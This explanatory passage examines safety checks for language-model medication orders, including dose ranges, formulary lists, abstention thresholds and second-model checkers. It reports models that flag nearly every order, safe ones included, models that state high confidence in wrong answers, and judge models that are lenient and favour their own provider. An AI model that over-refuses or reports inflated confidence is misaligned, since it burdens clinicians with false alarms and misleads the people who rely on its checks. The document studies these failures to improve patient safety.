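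In *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, Bertsche (2026) used the records of 100 real elderly patients to ask four chatbots from October 2024 whether each patient's medicines needed a different dose because of their kidney function. For three of the four, answer quality fell as kidney function worsened, which is when the right dose matters most. However, the correlations were weak to moderate, and only eight patients had severely reduced kidney function. The quality score also counted features such as references, so it did not measure dose accuracy alone. More recently, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026), in *User Beware*, reported inaccurate and inconsistent dosing advice for patients with kidney impairment.

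Older models had this weakness too. *Large language models management of complex medication regimens* (2025) describes treatment plans that models from 2023 wrote for seven invented intensive-care patients. The models matched drugs with doses and routes correctly but did not consistently account for the individual patient. Reviewers found a potentially life-threatening recommendation in 16% of their assessments of GPT-4's plans and 57% of their assessments of Claude 2's.

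### The right drug in the wrong form

In the summer of 2025, *Large language models management of medications*, by Henry, Xu and colleagues, tested whether GPT-4o could list every form and strength sold in the United States for each of 290 drugs. Its list was complete and correct for 138 drugs, or 48% (the paper's summary gives 49%). On average, it left out 1.23 real products per drug and invented 1.14. Drugs with fewer than five products averaged 0.79 errors each, compared with 6.08 for drugs with more than ten.

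The researchers also gave GPT-4o the names of 38 drugs and asked for a full order for each, including the dose, route and frequency. Only 25 of the orders (65.8%) had no drug errors and no unsuitable abbreviations. Six had drug errors, of which these three show how the fields depend on each other:

| Order from GPT-4o | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| Bupropion 150 mg by mouth twice a day | This suits the sustained-release tablet. The order implies the ordinary tablet, which does not come in 150 mg and which patients take three or four times a day. |
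| Diltiazem 60 mg by mouth twice a day | This suits the 12-hour extended-release form. Patients take the ordinary form four times a day. |
| Diphenoxylate/atropine 5 mg/0.05 mg, one tablet four times a day as needed | Each tablet contains half that dose, so the order should say two tablets. It should also say that the drug is for diarrhoea. |

A membership check on the drug names would have passed all three orders. A check on strengths could have caught the bupropion error only if it had a separate list for each form. It would have missed the diltiazem error, because ordinary diltiazem tablets come in 60 mg.

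GPT-4o is two generations old, so these error rates are weak evidence about current models. The orders are still useful for testing a hospital's software, since a person could make the same mistakes.

### What a dose range catches

Many ordering systems compare the dose with a permitted range. Suppose a hospital allows between 20 and 90 mg of the antibiotic amoxicillin per kilogram of a child's weight each day. Its protocol sets 45 mg per kg for chest infections and 90 mg per kg for ear infections. A child who weighs 20 kg has a chest infection, so the right dose is:

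45 mg per kg × 20 kg = 900 mg a day, given as 450 mg twice a day

For this child, the permitted range is 20 × 20 = 400 mg to 90 × 20 = 1,800 mg a day.

| What the model did | Daily dose | Result of the range check |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated correctly | 900 mg | passes |
| Misplaced the decimal point upwards | 9,000 mg | fails |
| Misplaced the decimal point downwards | 90 mg | fails |
| Gave 30% too much | 1,170 mg | passes |
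| Used the dose for an ear infection | 1,800 mg | passes |
| Ordered the whole day's dose twice a day | 1,800 mg | passes |
| Read the child's weight, 44 pounds, as 44 kg | 1,980 mg | fails, but only if the check uses the right weight |

A dose-range check is reliable only if the patient data is correct. In the last case, a check that used the same wrong weight would allow up to 90 × 44 = 3,960 mg, so it would pass the overdose.

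How wide the range is determines which errors it can catch. Let L be the lowest permitted dose and H the highest. An error that multiplies the right dose by k is hardest to catch when the right dose is L, because the result, k × L, may still be below H. The range therefore catches every such error only if:

H / L < k

The same condition applies to errors that divide the dose by k. In the example, H / L is 1,800 / 400 = 4.5, so the range catches every tenfold error but not every twofold one. A wider range can miss tenfold errors too. The opioid doses in Marton and colleagues' test ran from the equivalent of 5 mg to 120 mg of morphine a day, a ratio of 24. A range that included all of them would accept 100 mg for a patient who needed 10 mg.

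Catching every 30% overdose would require a range whose upper limit is less than 1.3 times its lower limit, which would reject the correct dose for many patients. Software that derives the dose from the reason for treatment can set a narrower range for each reason. Staff also learn to ignore a check that rejects too many safe orders. Some language models already reject too many. In April 2026, *A Three-Tier Operational Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* tested 40 models on 492 hospital medication-safety scenarios. Three models flagged every unsafe order but cleared fewer than a quarter of the safe ones.

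Nusrat tested how well a range check catches errors without repeating the calculation. For each type of medical physics problem, he set a range that covered the middle 95% of correct results and flagged anything outside it. This caught 37% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 5% of the correct results. More than half of the planted errors changed the result by over 20%, so many of the missed errors were not small. The five best models caught at least 96.7% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the correct results.

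A range check also needs the dose, the time and the drug in separate fields. Kousar and colleagues wrote a simple program to extract these from their questions and apply the label limits. It could process only 38 of the 230 questions, and it got about a third of those right.

### Enforcing the range while the model writes

A developer can also build the permitted dose range into constrained decoding, so that the model can output only doses within it. However, this can hide a mistake that a later check would have caught.

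Suppose the same child has an ear infection and needs 1,800 mg a day. The model treats that daily total as a single dose, multiplies it by three and starts to write 5,400. If it writes one digit at a time, the software permits "5", "54" and "540", because each can lead to a number between 400 and 1,800. It then blocks the last zero, so the order is for 540 mg a day, which is within the range but less than a third of what the child needs. If the software had checked the dose only after the model finished, it would have rejected 5,400 mg and alerted someone.

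Cutting off a digit can also correct an error by chance. A model about to write 9,000 instead of 900 would have to stop at 900. But the pharmacy sees only the final number, so it can't tell whether the cut corrected the dose or made it wrong.

Without a range, the dose field would accept 5,400 mg, just as a calendar would accept the wrong meeting lengths in Ray's experiment.

### Restricting the strength to products on sale

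Another option is to permit only strengths that manufacturers sell. This rules out a 265 mg naproxen tablet and catches many tenfold errors, since few drugs come in strengths that far apart. But warfarin, which prevents blood clots, comes in both 1 mg and 10 mg tablets, so a list of strengths would not catch a tenfold error between them.

A strength is also different from a dose. The child with the chest infection needs 450 mg of amoxicillin twice a day, which a parent can measure as 9 ml of a liquid containing 250 mg per 5 ml. If the schema allowed only marketed strengths in the dose field, the model could not enter 450 mg and might choose 400 or 500 mg instead. The schema needs separate fields for the product's strength and the amount the patient takes, and the software should check that the two agree. That check would have caught GPT-4o's order for one diphenoxylate/atropine tablet.

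### Lists of complete orders

When each field has its own list, the model can choose any combination of values. With ten doses, three routes and five frequencies, a single drug has 150 possible orders, of which a hospital's pharmacists might approve only a dozen. The hospital can list those dozen as complete orders and make the model choose one. If the list includes methotrexate 10 mg by mouth once a week but not once a day, the model cannot choose the dangerous daily order. This works best for standard adult doses, because a dose that depends on weight can take too many values to list.

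The model still has to pick the right order for the patient. Chen, Jiang and colleagues tested something close to this, using 1,547 prescribing decisions from the records of 584 American hospital patients. For each decision, the model read the patient's history and chose from a list of about seven options, each combining a drug, a dose and a route. On average, two options on each list were correct.

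None of the 16 models chose exactly the right set of options in even half of the questions. GPT-5 scored highest, at 48.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored 47.9%. When only one option was right, GPT-5 chose it alone 69.2% of the time. The researchers counted what the hospital's doctors had ordered as correct and used GPT-5 models to write the wrong options. A physician reviewed 95 of the wrong options and judged 96.8% of them clearly inappropriate for the patient, so faults in the answer key are unlikely to explain most of the errors.

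Some of the errors conflicted with the patient's record. GPT-5.4 chose enoxaparin, a form of heparin, for a patient with a recorded heparin allergy. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose concentrated glucose for a patient whose blood glucose was high. GPT-5.4 also chose intravenous magnesium, which the kidneys remove from the body, for a patient whose blood test suggested poor kidney function.

When Chen and colleagues repeated the patient's allergies at the end of the prompt, the models corrected 85.4% of their allergy errors. The original prompt had also included the allergies, so the position of this information in a long prompt affected whether the models used it.

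## Checks on meaning, and the option to give no answer

A model limited to a list of complete orders can still choose one that suits a different patient. To catch a valid but wrong answer, a check needs information that is not in the list, such as the model's uncertainty, what the drug is for or what else the patient takes. The system can also abstain, passing the case to a person instead of choosing an entry.

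### "None of these"

A developer can add "none of these" to the list, and the software will then permit it like any other entry. Whether this helps depends on how readily the model picks it.

In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) took questions from three medical question sets and replaced the right answer with an option to abstain. On difficult cases from a medical journal, with three wrong answers to choose from, GPT-5.2 picked "None of the Above" about half the time and a wrong answer the other half. GPT-4o abstained about 30% of the time. GPT-5.2 abstained in only 25% of cases when the option read "I don't know" and in 20% when it read "I need assistance", although choosing any of the three options had the same effect.

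Models abstained less often when the options included more wrong answers. As the number of wrong answers rose from one to three, GPT-5.2's abstention rate fell three to four times as fast as its accuracy on questions that included the right answer. A formulary contains far more than three wrong entries, though most would be clearly irrelevant to a given patient. Within model families, larger models were better at picking the right answer, but their ability to reject wrong ones did not improve as much.

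A newer model did better with "None of the above" but badly with "I don't know". In *Jev in Medicine*, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol 1,373 exam questions, 277 of which had no right answer among the four ordinary options. Every question also offered "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer", and a schema limited the model to the listed options. GPT-6 Sol chose "None of the above" for 73.9% of the questions where it was correct, but chose "I don't know" for only 8.6% of the questions where that was correct.

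The same study tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each of up to 255 preset options instead of writing text. It did worse on the first measure (53.9%) and about as badly on the second (10.5%). A hundred of the questions were about a nonexistent organ, and Jev gave an ordinary medical answer to 52 of them.

The prompts did not warn either model that some questions had no answer. In earlier research that Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho cite, such a warning raised GPT-4o's recognition of unanswerable questions from 3.7% to about half.

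An instruction that allows a model to abstain has to state the right condition for abstaining. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) compares "If you are unsure, answer ABSTAIN" with "If none of the given choices is correct, answer ABSTAIN". Only the second fits a formulary with a missing drug. If a model has correctly identified hydroxyurea as the drug a patient needs, but hydroxyurea isn't listed, the first instruction doesn't apply because the model isn't unsure.

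Step-by-step blocking can also prevent the model from choosing the extra option. A model about to write "hydroxyurea" will probably start with "hydroxy", and once the software has accepted that token, it can no longer permit "none of these". A developer could avoid this by first asking separately whether the list contains the right drug.

### When to refer a case

Software can also decide to abstain on the model's behalf, if the chance that the top entry is right is too low. How low is too low depends on what the two outcomes cost. Let W be the cost of giving a wrong drug, R the cost of referring the case to a pharmacist, and p the probability that the top entry is right. Accepting the entry costs (1 − p) × W on average, and referring it costs R, so the software should accept only if:

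p > 1 − R / W

Suppose a referral counts as a loss of one unit, perhaps ten minutes of a pharmacist's time, and a wrong drug as a loss of 20. The threshold is then 1 − 1/20 = 95%. For a skin cream, where a mistake might be a loss of only 4 units, it falls to 75%. For an opioid, where the loss might be 500, it rises to 99.8%, and the hospital may as well refer every case. The formula assumes that the pharmacist is always right. If pharmacists also make mistakes, referral is worth less and the threshold should be lower.

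Estimating p is harder. If the software can read the model's probabilities, it has two useful signals, the blocked probability and the gap between the top two remaining entries. The table shows four cases with invented numbers. The remaining entries keep their original proportions, as in exact conditioning.

| Case | Blocked probability | Top two entries after blocking | Right drug |
|---|---|---|---|
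| The right drug is not on the list | 0.86 | hydralazine 0.69, hydroxyzine 0.19 | hydroxyurea |
| The right drug is listed under another name | 0.79 | paracetamol 0.96, acetazolamide 0.02 | paracetamol |
| Two listed drugs are close | 0.02 | hydroxyzine 0.53, hydralazine 0.43 | hydroxyzine |
| The model is confidently wrong | 0.01 | hydralazine 0.97, hydroxyzine 0.02 | hydroxyzine |

In the first case, the model originally gave hydralazine a probability of 0.10, which rose to 0.69 only because blocking removed its main competitor. If the formulary had listed neither hydroxyzine nor hydroxychloroquine, which has the remaining 0.12, hydralazine's probability would have risen to 1. The software therefore has to check the probabilities before it rescales them.

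A rule that refers any case with more than half its probability blocked would catch the missing drug. It would also needlessly refer the second case, where the blocked answer, "acetaminophen", was another name for paracetamol. Brand names, abbreviations and variant spellings inflate the blocked probability in the same way. To correct this, the system can use a database of synonyms to add up the probabilities of all the names for each drug before measuring how much is still blocked. Paracetamol's probability then rises to 0.99, and the case needs no referral.

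The third case has almost no blocked probability, but the small gap between the two drugs gives it away. Neither signal catches the fourth.

Many commercial services don't reveal token probabilities, so developers ask the model to state its own confidence. In the exam test, GPT-6 Sol gave a probability of at least 0.9 for 93.2% of its answers, but only 85.9% of those were right. It also gave a probability that high for three quarters of its wrong answers.

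With the costs above, acting on those figures would be worse than referring every question. Out of 1,000 questions, the software would accept 932 answers, about 131 of them wrong, and refer the other 68. The errors would cost about 2,630 units and the referrals 68, for a total of nearly 2,700, while referring all 1,000 questions would cost 1,000. Jev was more cautious, with 52.9% of its answers at 0.9 or above and 93.4% of those right, but its total would still be about 1,170. A fifth of these questions had no ordinary right answer, which is probably a larger share than a hospital would see and would make these totals too high for everyday use.

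Jev was better calibrated than GPT-6 Sol on this test, meaning that its stated probabilities more closely matched its actual results. But when Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho kept only the most confident half of each model's answers, the two models were equally accurate. On complex diagnostic cases, about a quarter of the answers to which Jev gave a probability of 0.9 or above were wrong. A hospital therefore has to find its own confidence threshold for each kind of task by marking the model's answers on its own cases.

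### Matching the drug to its purpose

Software can reject an order for hydralazine to treat itching without a measure of the model's confidence. It needs a table of the conditions each drug treats and a reliable statement of the indication, the condition the prescriber is treating.

The best evidence on look-alike names comes from a Chicago hospital system. In *Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors* (2014), Galanter, Bryson and colleagues studied alerts that appeared when a clinician ordered certain drugs without a matching condition on the patient's problem list, such as metformin for a patient with no record of diabetes. The clinician could add a condition, dismiss the alert or cancel the order.

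The researchers counted an alert as an intercepted error only if the clinician abandoned the order and, within five minutes, ordered a drug with a similar name for the same patient. Two reviewers then read the patient's chart, and if either found a plausible reason for the first drug, the case did not count. Of 127,458 alerts, 176 (1.4 per thousand) met these criteria.

More than half of the 176 errors involved one drug, fluticasone, which clinicians had ordered in its general form when they wanted the nasal one. Another 16 were mix-ups between metoprolol, a heart drug, and metoclopramide, which treats nausea. The errors came from 39 pairs of drug names, only three of which were on the most widely used list of confusable names. Pairs that shared their first three letters made up about half of the 39 but accounted for 81% of the errors, which fits the problem with drop-down menus described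 earlier.

The study can't show how many errors got past the alerts, because nobody counted them. The alerts also covered only selected drugs, mostly ones with few uses. A drug that has many uses or treats a common condition will match something on most patients' problem lists. If a doctor orders hydralazine by mistake for a patient with high blood pressure, the record contains a good reason for the drug, so no alert appears.

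#### Starting from the diagnosis

Prescribers can also choose the indication first and pick from the drugs that treat it. Touchdose, a tool for children's medicine, works this way. It takes the child's age and weight from the record, shows only suitable treatments for the chosen indication, and calculates the dose, frequency and route.

Feather, Appelbaum and colleagues (2025) tested the tool on a children's ward and in a children's emergency department at a London teaching hospital. Their paper, *Evaluating the impact of an indication-based, patient-specific prescribing tool on prescribing errors*, reports errors in 1.2% of 241 orders written with the tool and 7.14% of 1,567 standard orders. The error rate fell more on the ward (from 9.1% to 1.1%) than in the emergency department (from 4.9% to 1.4%). Every error with the tool occurred because the prescriber did not follow its recommendation.

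The difference is large, but 1.2% of 241 orders is only three errors. By a standard calculation, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.3% and 3.6%. The study compared periods before and after the tool's introduction and did not assign prescribers at random, so the staff, the patients or the drugs they needed may also have differed. People with an interest in the tool did some of the research. Bryony Dean Franklin, one of the study's authors, helped develop it. *Comparing safety, performance and user perceptions of a patient-specific indication-based prescribing tool* (Feather, Clarke and colleagues, 2024), an earlier randomised test with simulated orders, lists the company behind the tool among its authors' affiliations.

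The result also combines wrong-drug errors with other kinds. The researchers counted any dose more than 10% outside the recommended range as an error, and a tool that calculates doses will prevent many of those. Franklin told The Pharmaceutical Journal that she thinks the tool would make look-alike errors less likely because prescribers have to match the drug to the indication. Her expectation is reasonable, but the study did not test it separately.

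*Indication documentation and indication-based prescribing within electronic prescribing systems*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial of a prototype in which prescribers entered the indication first and then saw the drugs of choice. The prototype's error rate was 5.5%, compared with an average of 29.7% for two existing systems, and prescribers finished their orders faster with it.

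#### Using the same check on a model

A schema can require a reason as well as a drug, and software can check that the two match. The reason should come from the doctor's note, and the schema should ask for it before the drug. A model that has already written "hydralazine" may well give "high blood pressure" as the reason, because that is what usually follows hydralazine in text. The check would then pass even though the patient does not have high blood pressure.

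An indication check works best for drugs whose names look alike but whose uses differ. It would separate penicillin from penicillamine for a chest infection, and sodium chloride from sodium acid phosphate for low sodium. It can't separate morphine from hydromorphone, because both treat pain, or olanzapine from quetiapine, or most other drugs in the same class. A model that has learned a drug's class affix but little else is likely to confuse drugs within that class, so the check may catch a smaller share of models' errors than of errors by people who click on the wrong line.

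### Rules over the whole medication list

A drug can suit the patient's condition and still be dangerous with something else the patient takes. Checking each order on its own can't catch this, so the software needs the patient's full medication list and a table of drugs that interact.

Agarwal, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026), in *From Scores to Safe Sets*, built such a rule into the last step of a system that recommends a hospital patient's whole set of drugs. A language-model classifier scores each of 151 drugs for the patient. The software then chooses the set with the highest total score, subject to two conditions: the set contains a fixed number of drugs, K, and no more than B interacting pairs. In symbols, with x = 1 for a drug in the set and x = 0 for any other:

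maximise s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s₁₅₁x₁₅₁, where the x's add up to K and at most B interacting pairs have both x's equal to 1

The usual method starts with the highest-scoring drugs and removes them one at a time until few enough interactions remain. This can miss the best combination. Suppose the system must choose two drugs that do not interact. Drug A scores 0.9, B scores 0.8, C scores 0.7 and D scores 0.2, and A interacts with both B and C. The usual method starts with A and B, drops B because it scores lower, can't add C, and ends with A and D, which total 1.1. An exact search checks every permitted pair and finds B and C, which total 1.5. Swapping one drug at a time would not get from A and D to B and C, because replacing A with B or C lowers the total.

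Agarwal and colleagues compared the methods on American hospital records, treating the drugs patients had received as the correct answers. They measured accuracy as the number of drugs on both the method's list and the patient's list, divided by the number on either. Under the strictest of three main limits, the exact search scored 0.4027 and the best stepwise method 0.3963. The gain of 0.0064 amounts to about one more matching drug for every six patients. Under the loosest limit, the gain was 0.0021.

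Tightening the limit lowered accuracy for every method. The exact search's accuracy fell from 0.4207 at the loosest limit to 0.4027 at the strictest, meaning the recommendations matched doctors' prescriptions less closely. They were not necessarily worse, since some of the doctors' combinations may have been unwise. But many interactions are mild, or manageable with a blood test or a lower dose, and doctors accept them knowingly.

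The table of interactions lists 1,425 pairs of drugs that interact, with no information about severity, dose, timing or the patient's kidney function. The average set contained about 27 drugs, which makes 351 possible pairs, and even the strictest limit allowed about 28 of those pairs to interact. A limit on the number of interacting pairs could permit one lethal combination and forbid a dozen trivial ones. An interaction missing from the table would not count towards the limit.

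Because the number of drugs is fixed, the software has to replace any interacting drug it removes, whether or not the patient needs another. The fixed number suited the experiment, which compared methods on sets of equal size, but in a hospital it would be safer to flag the combination and let a pharmacist decide. The rule also misses wrong drugs that don't interact with any others in the set.

### A second model as checker

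A second language model can read the whole record and consider facts that no table contains. It is more useful if it makes different mistakes from the first model.

Suppose one model gives 8 valid but wrong answers in 100, and a second model, used as a checker, misses one in ten wrong answers in general. If the checker's misses were unrelated to the first model's mistakes, fewer than one wrong answer in 100 would get through. But two models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes about a rare drug. If the checker missed six in ten of the first model's wrong answers, almost five in 100 would get through.

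*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, the study that found the Monomil XL mistakes, shows what such a reviewer does well and badly. The system used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and had no access to drug references. It read the coded records of 277 patients, and an experienced clinician assessed its reports. The researchers had chosen the sample to include many patients with likely medication problems.

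The system flagged all 206 patients who had a problem and wrongly flagged 12 of the 71 who did not. It described every problem correctly and proposed the right action, or correctly found nothing to do, for only 46.9% of patients. A clinician would still have had to work out what the problem was.

Only 25 of the system's 178 failures (14%) were factual errors, and five of those concerned what a medicine contains. More often, the system acted too soon on incomplete information (51 failures) or applied a guideline without adjusting it for the patient (49). It recommended that a frail 80-year-old woman restart all four heart medicines she had stopped nine months earlier. Another 30 failures came from misunderstanding British practice. One patient was prescribed ramipril in two strengths because no single tablet provides the intended dose of 3.75 mg. The system called this a duplication and advised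 stopping one of them.

The system also gave different verdicts on the same patient from run to run. When the researchers ran it ten times on each patient, it repeated an initial concern 96.4% of the time, but an initial finding of no problem only 62.9% of the time. A hospital that reran the check until it found no problem would learn very little.

#### Can a model tell the wrong version from the right one?

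A checker can flag every unsafe order by flagging nearly everything. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) tested for this with pairs of clinical notes that differed by one sentence. Only one note in each pair contained an error. The model received each note separately and got credit only if it flagged the note with the error and cleared the other.

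A coin toss would classify both notes correctly in 25% of pairs. Of 15 downloadable models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, 13 scored below that on average, and the best scored 28.0%. Gemma 3 4B flagged 94.2% of the notes with errors but cleared only 7.2% of the correct ones.

This doesn't show up in the usual measures. On a test with equal numbers of correct and incorrect notes, a program that flags every note finds all the errors, and half of its flags are right. Its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67, which looks respectable, but it never judges both notes in a pair correctly. On the largest English test, the three models with the highest F1 scores had the three lowest pair scores.

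The models often quoted the sentence with the error but flagged the corrected note too. In the largest English test, among pairs where a model flagged both notes, it had quoted that sentence in about 70% on average. Telling the models to prefer "no error" when the evidence was ambiguous changed how often they flagged notes, but did not reliably make them better at distinguishing notes with errors from corrected ones.

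These models are small by current standards. GPT-5 mini, the only commercial model in the study, got both notes right in 42.3% of pairs on one test. The strongest models of late 2026 may do much better, but a hospital should see how often a model gets both notes in a pair right before relying on it.

#### Lenient judges

Models used as checkers can also be too generous. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted half of the user's last message from medical conversations and collected replies from four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. A careful reply would acknowledge that something was missing. The same four models then judged a sample of 50 replies and credited between 66% and 84% of them with appropriate caution. One independent clinician credited 52% and another 70%, so all four models were more lenient than the first clinician, but not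 all were more lenient than the second.

Models also tended to rate replies from their own provider more favourably, even after Afrasyab adjusted for each judge's overall leniency. The sample was small, but the result is a reason to pick a checker from a different company than the model it checks.

#### Checking the spelling

Some checkers have a much narrower purpose. *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models* describes two small models that check whether a drug name is misspelled. The researchers trained them on names from RxNorm and on versions of those names with random typing errors, then tested them on nursing-home records, using names that had not appeared in training. The better model, CharBERTDrug, caught 78% of the misspelled names, and 63% of its warnings were correct.

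A dictionary caught almost every misspelling, but fewer than half of its warnings were right because it flagged every name it did not contain. The new models also flagged correctly spelled names, but less often. Of the 100 names that every method got wrong, 99 were correctly spelled, and most of those were brand names, such as Veozah.

A detector like this can clean up notes before a language model reads them. It finds nothing to flag after constrained decoding, because every answer then comes from the list.

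### What a person notices

Most of these checks end with a warning for a person to review. People who see too many warnings stop reading them, which is known as alert fatigue.

This is hard to avoid when errors are rare. Suppose one order in a thousand is for the wrong drug, and a checker catches every one but also flags 16.9% of correct orders, the rate at which the NHS system raised concerns about patients who had no problem. In 10,000 orders, it would raise 10 real alarms and about 1,690 false ones, so a pharmacist would have to dismiss about 169 false alarms for every error. In the Chicago hospitals, clinicians saw 724 alerts for each name mix-up they caught. Those alerts were still worth showing because they also helped keep the problem lists complete.

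*Preventing dispensing errors by alerting for drug confusions* reports how pharmacy staff responded to a pop-up question, such as whether they meant dexamethasone or dexamphetamine. The pop-up appeared whenever a patient received one of the listed drugs for the first time, and staff could dismiss it with one click. Of the staff who had noticed it, 74.6% said they checked the drug and 15.4% said they ignored it because they knew they had the right one. Only 8.8% said it had ever prevented a mix-up in their pharmacy.

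The 15.4% may have been right nearly every time, but someone who has confused two names also feels sure they have the right drug. A familiar name probably gets less scrutiny than an invented one, though the survey did not measure this. A pharmacist won't recognize an invented name, but an order for hydralazine 25 mg looks like hundreds of others they have filled.

Seeing the model's answer first may also sway the reader. The clinician in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* had the system's report on screen while reviewing each patient, and agreed with it about whether there was a problem in 95.7% of cases. The researchers would have expected at most 87.8%, based on how often the system gave the same answer on repeated runs, and they attribute the difference to the report's influence on the clinician. The estimate is rough because consistency is only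 an indirect guide to accuracy.

A hospital can make the human check more useful by showing fewer warnings and more information about the patient. Next to each drug, the screen could show the reason for treatment and the relevant test results, which revealed the wrong drug in the Aliabase case. It could show the second most likely drug only when the gap between the top two was small. For a random sample of orders, a pharmacist could choose the drug before seeing the model's choice. Disagreements in that sample would show how many mistakes the ordinary review misses.

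### Measuring the whole system

Once a system can abstain, its answers fall under four headings:

correct + invalid + valid but wrong + abstained = 100%

A single accuracy figure does not show the trade-offs among them. The table compares two hypothetical systems on 1,000 cases. For 100 of these, the testers have removed the right drug from the list, so abstaining is the only correct response. Neither system gives invalid answers. The penalty is 20 units for a wrong drug and 1 for a referral, as before.

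| Result | System A, always answers | System B, can abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Right drug listed (900 cases): correct | 855 | 810 |
| Right drug listed: valid but wrong | 45 | 18 |
| Right drug listed: abstained | 0 | 72 |
| Right drug removed (100 cases): valid but wrong | 100 | 40 |
| Right drug removed: abstained | 0 | 60 |
| Total cost | 2,900 | 1,292 |

An ordinary test would include only the first 900 cases and show 95% accuracy for A and 90% for B. B is much safer because it gives fewer than half as many wrong drugs, though it makes 132 referrals.

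A flat cost of 20 still treats every wrong drug alike. A better measure has clinicians grade the likely harm of each error and gives each grade a weight:

harm-weighted errors = (number of errors in each grade × weight of that grade), added over all grades

If a harmless error has a weight of 1 and a severe one has a weight of 1,000, a system that made 50 harmless substitutions would score 50, and one that ordered daily methotrexate once would score 1,000. The weights depend on judgement, so evaluators should also report the number of errors in each grade. In the NHS review, a clinician judged that 48.3% of the failures would have caused no harm and 43.5% mild harm if someone had followed the advice. One failure, a recommendation to stop a heart drug immediately, could have caused severe harm.

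When testers remove the right drug from a formulary, an acceptable alternative may remain, so a pharmacist has to confirm that none of the remaining entries will do. Similarly, when Afrasyab checked 33 of the shortened conversations, 14 could still be answered safely. Testers should also run the cases with and without a warning that the right drug may be missing, because a warning makes models look more cautious than they would be without one.

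Testing look-alike drug names requires matched cases, built like the pairs of clinical notes. One case calls for hydroxyzine, and the other changes a single fact so that it calls for hydralazine. The system gets credit only if it picks the right drug both times, so a model that always picks the more common drug would get half the cases right but earn no credit. Published lists of confusable names are a starting point, but the Chicago study suggests that most of the pairs a hospital finds will not be on them. Julia Scott, the informatics officer quoted earlier, would like ordering systems to have a button that lets prescribers record mistakes they have just caught. Those records would supply such pairs.

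The test also has to be large enough for the claim it supports. If the true rate of wrong drugs is one in a thousand, a test of 300 cases will find no wrong drugs about three times in four. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 cases with no wrong drugs.
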